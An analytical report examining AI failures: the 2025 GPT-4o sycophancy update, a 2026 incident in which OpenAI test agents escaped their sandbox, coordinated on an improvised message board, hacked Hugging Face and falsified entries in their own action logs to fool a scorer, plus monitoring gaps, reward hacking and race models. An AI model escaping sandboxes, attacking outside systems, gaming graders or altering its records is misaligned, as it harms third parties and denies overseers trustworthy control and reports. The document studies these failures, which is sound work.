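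A thorough test would have taken more work. Lambert argues that features such as memory, which lets ChatGPT use facts from a person's earlier conversations, are extremely hard to test because the company would have to imitate every sort of user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later measured a similar effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. When they gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question designed to invite flattery, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

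They also found that the popular explanation, that people simply reward flattery, is too broad. Across three sets of ratings, people chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. People often preferred agreement when the user was right. The exception most relevant to HH came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. When the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. Thumbs-up ratings also come from people judging answers to their own questions, so OpenAI had a particular reason to look closely at how the new signal was changing the model's behaviour.

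By 2026 OpenAI had a more general check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the openings of past conversations to a new model and examining how it continues them. In a trial on GPT-5.4, the team looked at kinds of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. According to their forum summary, the replay had predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI had plenty of old conversations in April 2025, and a replay might well have exposed HH's flattery if someone had thought to look for it.

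### Whether the fault stayed away

The rollback did not remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG anyway to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

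The main version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, scored 0.052 on the company's new sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the improvement on its own test may come from the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. But Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that two outside research groups found later GPT-5 models to be safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions.

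A milder form of the fault has persisted across the industry. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models in September 2026. A second model played a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages, and a third judged whether the assistant had given in or flattered the user. Failure rates ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent. These rates overstate everyday sycophancy because the researchers chose scenarios to provoke it. But 94 per cent of the failures the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply, so a test of single questions would have missed nearly all of them.

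Progress has not been steady at other companies either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models on a scale where lower is better. The newest generation's best model scored 1.42, almost the same as the 1.43 of a small model from two generations earlier. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how to train sycophancy out of a model, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

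These results concern two faults. One is the sudden jump in sycophancy that came with the HH update, which a modest test or a little more trust in the testers would probably have stopped. The other is a background tendency toward sycophancy, which was there before HH and is still there in models from every company that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. An observer can count the jump against OpenAI's practice and the background tendency as modest evidence of technical difficulty. HH was in general use for only a few days, so many of the worst stories about ChatGPT concern the background tendency. The Times found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, and reported such cases through the spring and summer of 2025.

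### Hindsight

Once a model has failed, its testers' earlier unease looks like an obvious warning. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it was. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had read that the British won gave that outcome a probability of 57 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent among those who did not know the result. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, put that outcome at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the effect remained.

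In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found the same bias in judgments about precautions. They asked people whether a city should pay for someone to watch a bridge in winter in case of floods. Of those deciding in advance, 24 per cent thought the risk justified the expense. Among people who learned that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight made almost no difference.

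Judging the GPT-4o case therefore takes more than an intention to be fair. One safeguard is to rely on evidence from before the outcome. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, the research of 2022 and 2023 and the testers' discussion all came before the release. But the employees described that discussion months later, and may remember it as clearer than it was. The Slack messages themselves would be better evidence.

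The value of such warnings also depends on how often they turn out to be wrong. If testers found half of all new models "off" and most of those models did well, their unease about HH was weak evidence of a problem. Nobody outside the company knows how often this happened. A run of false alarms would make the decision easier to excuse, but it can also lead an organisation to ignore real warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this drift the normalisation of deviance.

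But OpenAI could have acted on the testers' complaints without assuming that testers are always right. It could have delayed the update for a week while someone wrote a few hundred questions that invited flattery and compared HH's answers with the old version's. By the arithmetic above, even without hindsight, a complaint that is right only one time in ten can justify a short delay when the product has hundreds of millions of users.

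### Normal accidents

A more radical objection is that some systems will fail however careful people are. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his account, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster when a system has two properties. The first is complex interactions, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, where each step follows the last so quickly that people have no time to notice a mistake and stop it from spreading. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system. Extra safety devices may not help much, since each one adds parts that can interact.

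If AI development is like this, then looking for a missing check is misleading. People will find one after every accident, the developer will add it, and the next accident will come from a combination that nobody considered. HH fits half of this description. Several changes that each looked harmless combined to do damage, inside a model that its makers could not inspect the way an engineer inspects a valve. Lambert makes a point similar to Perrow's when he complains that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it improved its tests.

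The other half of Perrow's theory, tight coupling, fits badly. OpenAI chose the release date, had time to listen to its testers and needed only about a day to restore the older version. Such loose coupling gives people a chance to recover from surprises. Even in Tempe, where the last seconds before the crash were tightly coupled, Uber had months to watch the recordings or put a second employee back in the car. Perrow himself attributed most accidents to ordinary failures of parts, people or management, which he distinguished from normal accidents. Overruling a warning is one of those ordinary failures.

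Other scholars have questioned whether such accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties. A Berkeley group including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run for long periods with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup staff and letting junior people stop an operation. Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) with a history of near-disasters involving American nuclear weapons, some of which safety systems had helped to cause. The dispute is still open, and it matters more for AI agents that act quickly without supervision than for a chatbot that a company can withdraw overnight. If Perrow is right about such agents, some of their blind spots will count as evidence of technical difficulty, because no practical set of tests would have covered every combination.

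### Checks that nobody would pay for

The last objection is that some failures are hard to classify as either technical difficulty or bad practice. Suppose a test reliably finds dangerous faults but takes two years for each model, so no company with rivals would run it. On a strict reading, the failure counts as bad practice because the check existed and the developer skipped it. But it seems odd to call alignment easy when doing it properly takes longer than any developer can wait. Some researchers call the extra time and resources needed to make a system safe the "alignment tax", and a tax too high for any developer to accept is a difficulty in any practical sense.

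This objection is largely right. The definition of technical difficulty allows a developer as much time as it needs, but the time needed is part of how hard alignment is. An observer should therefore record how many weeks and how much money the missing check would have taken, not just that it was possible.

However, a company may refuse to pay for a check because it costs more than the product is worth, or because the company could afford it only if rivals had to pay too. Few pharmaceutical companies would spend years on clinical trials if a competitor could sell an untested drug in the meantime. They can afford the trials because regulators require them of every company. If an AI developer would have paid for a check had all its competitors been required to run it, the obstacle was competitive pressure and not the difficulty of the check.

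In HH's case, the missing check would have been a small burden. OpenAI had already paid for the testers' opinion, and it built the missing test within months while competing as hard as before. Its later conduct also suggests that a company in a race can act on bad results about a model's behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October 2026 because the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so one cancelled release doesn't show that it would always do the same.

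Removing the background sycophancy has a bigger downside, because some of the warmth that users like goes with it. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its rate of sycophantic failures fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent. In a separate set of conversations, the share in which it ignored or mishandled the user's feelings rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. Companies have reason to fear that trade-off. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that the company soon gave paying customers the old model back, The Decoder reports. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

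The trade-off may be less severe than that episode suggests. With a longer instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 8.2 per cent without worsening how it handled users' feelings. The researchers had tuned this instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

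## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: a failure with both causes

Poor practice and technical difficulty are harder to separate in the Hugging Face break-in than in the flattery caused by OpenAI's 2025 update, fifteen months earlier. Several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble and let the work continue, which was poor practice. The agents had also picked up habits in training that nobody at OpenAI intended, which is evidence of technical difficulty. But their training continued while staff set the warnings aside, so the poor practice probably strengthened the habits.

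### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, and switches off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have, to measure the most a model can do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet.

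Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, seen a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of source code. No person had told them to do this. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced.

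Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

### Almost eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident, the technical report and a blog post of the same day, give this record:

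| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, an alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it knew of and rebuilt it |
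| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse because it overruled a warning that responders had already investigated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had traced the alarm to agents using the message board to move through the network. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so their cooperation already broke the test's rules. A test that asks agents to attack software probably sets off many harmless alarms, and staff would never finish if they stopped work for each one, but the responders knew the cause of this one.

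Eight days later, the leaders responding to the outage did not have that information. OpenAI writes that neither the existence of the message board nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The information had got no further than Gupta's complaint about Bing had. The leaders treated the outage as a security fault, closed the gaps and restarted the tests within two days, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. If the leaders had known that agents had been exchanging messages for weeks, they would have had a reason to examine the model as well as the software, though they might not have kept the tests off for longer.

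The alert of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, in what the company describes as a separate line of activity. While dealing with that break-in, OpenAI's staff found passwords and keys that turned out to match those Hugging Face had replaced after its breach. Without this break-in, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what the agents had done elsewhere.

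The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet, which is true of one team. When leaders restarted the tests in July, the failure was in communication rather than in ignoring a danger they understood.

OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the company's technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". The blog post's wording is an admission that the response fell short of what the company expects, not just that things might have gone differently. Neither document explains the difference. Outside lawyers had helped with the response and may have preferred the milder word, which Axios and The Next Web quoted. The harsher version is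 more credible because the company had no reason to invent it.

A further warning came to light in September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new protections followed. The reporters had seen the messages, which are better evidence than anyone's memory. The emails support the conclusion that executives had heard about the gap in monitoring before the agents exploited it, which is narrower than Marcus's view that OpenAI should replace its management.

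### The safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI's customers use its models through a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and a feature called auto-review has a second model check risky actions before they happen. The agents in the July tests ran without this harness, system prompt or auto-review.

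After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model breaks into computers outside its task. It found that running the model with the production harness and system prompt could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. It also ran auto-review on records of the incident and reported that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tried. If these results are right, OpenAI already had safeguards that were easy to use and would have made the breach much less likely, but skipped them.

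OpenAI took both measurements itself, after the event, and calls them "preliminary experiments" in the technical report but omits that caution from the blog post. It writes only that the rate "can" drop that far. It is also unclear which model OpenAI tested. The hundredfold figure may not come from the research model, because OpenAI stopped all use of that model by 25 July and told outside investigators that its own researchers could no longer run it. A hundredfold drop also might not have been enough. About 700 agents joined the attack, and one per cent of that is seven, any one of which could have passed on what it found, though seven agents would have had far fewer others to help them.

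The clearest skipped check is chain-of-thought monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor is a second program that checks this text and the model's actions for signs of trouble. A monitor that only reads does not interfere with the agent, so it would not have distorted a test of the model's abilities. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. In August it claimed that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In October it replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach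 restricted environments*.

These replays overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising exactly this kind of behaviour. The results don't show what the monitors in use in June would have caught. An alert also isn't enough unless someone is willing to act on it. A cruder tool gave warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the test went on. OpenAI had no rule that day about when to stop. Under a rule it has since written, staff are expected to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

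Some of the missing safeguards don't count against OpenAI. Its products include filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, but the test could not have run with those filters on. OpenAI connected the sandbox to an internal service that could fetch packages from the internet because agents need to install software. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws in that service that nobody had known about.

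But OpenAI had relied heavily on a single barrier, and security engineers assume that any one barrier may fail. OpenAI removed the service from its research environment after the breach. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training frontier models with no live internet access as "the responsible approach". Stricter isolation took substantial engineering work and delayed research, but it didn't require a new discovery.

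### What the agents had learned in training

Better barriers would have contained the agents, but the lack of them doesn't explain why the agents were trying to get out. The evidence on that question comes mostly from OpenAI's review of its training records.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as its designers intended. Researchers have known about this for at least a decade. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program learned to steer a boat in circles, repeatedly collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that elaborate forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. Agents searched for hidden files and for the code that would grade them, and probed the limits of their tools.

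Some of this behaviour earned rewards. One agent had to recreate software that it could test only from the outside. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, and the training then made similar behaviour more likely. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that taught agents to cooperate through an approved tool.

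A sceptic could also blame all of this on carelessness. One early episode, on 8 May, began when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, asking it to use files on the internet while blocking it from the internet. Someone could have checked that task. OpenAI replies that its training runs are too large for it to make sure every task is solvable in the intended way, and that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to draw a line for the model to learn. Both points are fair, and a training method is poor if it works only when people have checked every one of a vast number of tasks.

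Tasks that agents could not solve also contributed to the July incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the remaining tasks. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more than any customer can buy.

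The scoring gave the agents no reason to stop. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could easily have changed the marks, and it is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. This may not be enough, because a penalty applies only to cheating that a grader catches, so it may partly teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

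The same article describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. If small rewards for cheating in one place can encourage rule-breaking in another, a developer has to catch nearly all of those rewards, and nobody has shown how to do that.

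### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked.

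OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At its peak, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. Many people assumed instead that the agents were after the answers. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper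 problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) described the attack that way, and OpenAI also named the search for solutions as a main cause.

Two of the findings are especially strong evidence of technical difficulty. First, the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw, and the agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways around it, so the failure did not come from a vague request. Second, the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because it might help all of them cheat and because they tended to help other agents, which some did even when it set back their own task. A minority refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the hacking of Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and left.

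The investigators also found that at least a fifth of the agents had shown interest in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they spotted were small, obvious trials. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer and not people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

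The terms of the investigation limit what can be concluded from it. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and could remove any information that was not already public. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, to protect intellectual property. The investigators could not run that model. To read the material, they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They reported that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

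Most of the seven questions came from METR's own proposal for such inquiries. The agreement left out three of the proposal's other questions: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. It also left out the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The outsiders could therefore confirm what the agents did in July, but not why the model was inclined to do it or who at OpenAI had let it continue. The public depends on OpenAI for both answers. Its admissions about rewarded cheating and missed alerts are probably true, because they damage the company. The hundredfold figure deserves more suspicion, because it suggests that OpenAI's customers are safe.

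Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying", while the investigators thought it set an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the first data proved incomplete, and it gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Both judgments are reasonable, since no developer had to allow such a visit.

### The dispute over what it means

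Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote *Lessons from the hacks* on 9 August, before most of these details came out. He strongly agreed with a reader who called the episode "a neutral to positive update on alignment but a very negative update on safety". By safety he meant mainly the ability to prepare for trouble and watch for it. He thought the leading companies had more work than they could handle and were not watching their models closely enough. His judgment on safety has held up well. Two and a half weeks later, OpenAI's reports added evidence of the 27 June alert and of leaders who did not know about the message board.

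The half about alignment has held up less well. Lambert noticed that the agents shared resources and helped one another as good colleagues would, and he took this as a sign that training in helpfulness has a real effect on models. That may be right, but these agents helped one another do what their instructions forbade, so it is hard to call them aligned. Lambert granted that helpfulness did not excuse them. Some of his optimism still holds, because the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning, where a monitor could have read them, and seem to have had no aim beyond a passing score and their peers' success, which someone who had expected worse could call good news.

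Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees the incident as more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. He argues that an agent should never be able to rewrite the record of its own actions, and that ordinary network monitoring, which any experienced engineer would demand, could have exposed the agents sooner. He would examine the harness before looking for a deeper explanation. OpenAI disputes part of this, writing that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues did find false entries in the transcripts they received, but both findings could be true if the monitors read a different copy.

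Haldar's account is persuasive about why the attack went on for days without anyone noticing, but it explains little about why hundreds of agents took part against their instructions. A perfect log would have recorded the cheating, and someone might then have stopped it, but logging would not have made the model any less inclined to cheat.

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter had followed Bing's troubles in 2023, objected to OpenAI's approach on those grounds. He thought the company saw its problem as mostly a matter of ordinary repairs to known faults, and he disagreed. He still took the lapses seriously, and thought the worst was that staff saw the agents communicating and neither stopped them nor told their superiors. But he warned against confusing measures that block bad behaviour with measures that make a model less inclined to it.

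He also rejected OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. He argued that these conditions had helped to cause one another and would occur together more often in future. He is probably right. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and teamwork because those qualities are useful, and a test of the best models will always include tasks they cannot do. His stronger claim, that ordinary repairs will not be enough, was harder to support in August, when OpenAI had barely begun to try them.

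Cotra went further in a personal essay that did not speak for METR. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover through a route starting inside an AI company. After readers took this as a prediction of takeover within six months, she explained that she expected agents to be capable of the first step by then, which is to keep a hidden group of agents running inside the company without its permission. Later models might join the group and help conceal it while the company handed over more and more of its work. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that her essay revived discussion of whether lawmakers should hurry to slow the development of the most advanced models.

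Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and part of the leap she saw came from the conditions of the test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, given some of them enormous budgets, connected them all to one shared service and left their reasoning unread. A careful developer could change all of these conditions. Staff also began shutting the tests down within hours of the 19 July alert. But Cotra argued that these agents had hardly tried to hide from people, and that the methods they developed to fool the scorer could also corrupt the records people read. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* takes a similar view of the incident, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot".

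### Separating the two causes

Poor practice accounts for most of the damage. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and not resumed them until it understood the message board, its agents would almost certainly not have broken into Hugging Face two weeks later. Monitoring the tests from the beginning and acting on what it found would probably also have prevented the break-in, and neither step required a new technique.

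Technical difficulty explains why there was misbehavior to catch. A model that gave up honestly on an impossible task would have set off none of these alarms, and OpenAI's carelessness would have done no harm. Technical difficulty also helps explain why the repairs of early July failed so quickly. OpenAI closed the gaps that the agents had used, but the agents found others within about a day because the model had not changed.

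The two causes overlap in the weeks between late May and early July, when the research model was being trained with access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI says that the training reinforced the agents' use of improvised channels, and that this probably made it easier for them to think of a message board in July. If the team had reported what it saw in May, the company might therefore have avoided some of the misbehaviour as well as the breach. Nobody knows how much, because the records show that other kinds of cheating were increasing too. Anyone who treats everything the agents did as evidence that alignment is hard will also be counting some effects of OpenAI's negligence as technical difficulty.

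A smaller incident in September gives a somewhat cleaner comparison, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring by then. Even so, a model in training again left its sandbox, using a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. In the summer, the response had taken weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

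These are OpenAI's own figures. The September escape doesn't prove that the new training has failed, because retraining a model takes longer than installing a monitor. But the escape fits with the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and with the more than 100 comparable incidents that Fortune had counted by October, some of which involved other leading developers' agents. In November, after four months of work on the problem, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that during training it depends heavily on security and sandboxing instead.

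## Deciding whether competition caused the lapse

When the two employees emailed a warning about monitoring, OpenAI's executives answered by pointing to the release schedule. A schedule like that may come from race pressure, if a rival is about to launch something similar, but it may also come from a manager's promise to investors or from impatient customers. The reason affects what an observer should expect next. If rivals forced the hurry, a more careful manager in the same job might have done much the same, but a slower industry would not have made the company careful if the hurry had another cause.

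### How a race erodes care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race can lead sensible people to risk disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

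Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams, ranging from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* would stand for how much a firm loses by coming second.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*₁. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of

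*s*₁ × (1 − *e*)

which is the chance that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value of a rival's success. To win instead, the second team must make up the gap by cutting its own safety below *s*₁ − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under that number, so winning is worth almost

*s*₁ − Δ

The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s*₁ × (1 − *e*) is at least *s*₁ − Δ. Cancelling *s*₁ from both sides leaves

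*s*₁ ≤ Δ / *e*

Therefore, if the leader's safety exceeds its lead divided by enmity, the second team will cut corners and overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate steps. They assume that the leader chooses the highest safety level within this limit, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. The second team then expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing and could get no more than 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from winning, so it has no incentive to change its safety level.

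Both teams in this example know the exact risk and would prefer a safe result, but the leader takes the risk because it would lose the race if it took more care. Adding teams raises the risk, since the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the enmity is 1, the formulas in the paper give an average risk of disaster of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the risk would be 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals can be dangerous.

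The model describes a contest with a single prize, unlike most product launches. A company that releases a chatbot a month late loses some customers and carries on. In the model's terms, its enmity is low, and even a small lead would let it take plenty of care. Enmity is much higher among companies that believe the first to build a very powerful system will win everything, and this belief can put pressure on them even if it is mistaken.

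### Rivals that hold back

Later models have changed some of these conclusions. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive small leads are. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In this model, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless small leads nearly decide the race.

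Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine whether a race leaves its participants any choice. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

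When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk is high, both firms hold back out of self-interest, even without a regulator. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 6 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. The pair does better if both hold back once that risk exceeds the 4 percentage points of growth they give up. Even then, either firm might still gain by pulling ahead on its own.

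*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a different game with a similar structure. If each developer either always takes care or never does, two careful developers earn 59 each. A careless developer facing a careful one earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, so carelessness against a careful rival earns more on average until the risk of disaster passes about 52 per cent. But if both developers are careless, neither gains by becoming careful alone until the risk reaches 92 per cent, because the first to do so would fall behind and earn almost nothing.

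These results make competition a better excuse for some failures than for others. A firm with close rivals has an incentive to rush a product whose faults would only annoy its customers. The excuse is weaker for a danger that would ruin the firm too, because the firm and its rivals all want to avoid it. A firm that races towards such a danger may think the danger is small, or may expect, perhaps wrongly, that its rivals will race whatever it does. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their latest systems, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rivals respond.

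### Telling competition from other causes

In theory, competition can clearly erode care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which also models the AI race, treats this mechanism as "familiar" and concentrates on measuring its size. Showing that competition eroded care in a particular case requires evidence from inside the company or a good comparison.

The most direct evidence is a dated record showing that the company learned of a rival's upcoming launch, then moved its own launch earlier and shortened its testing. Ideally, the record includes a message from the time in which someone at the company gives the rival's launch as the reason. Without such a message, the dates prove little, because AI companies release products so often that almost any launch falls close to a rival's.

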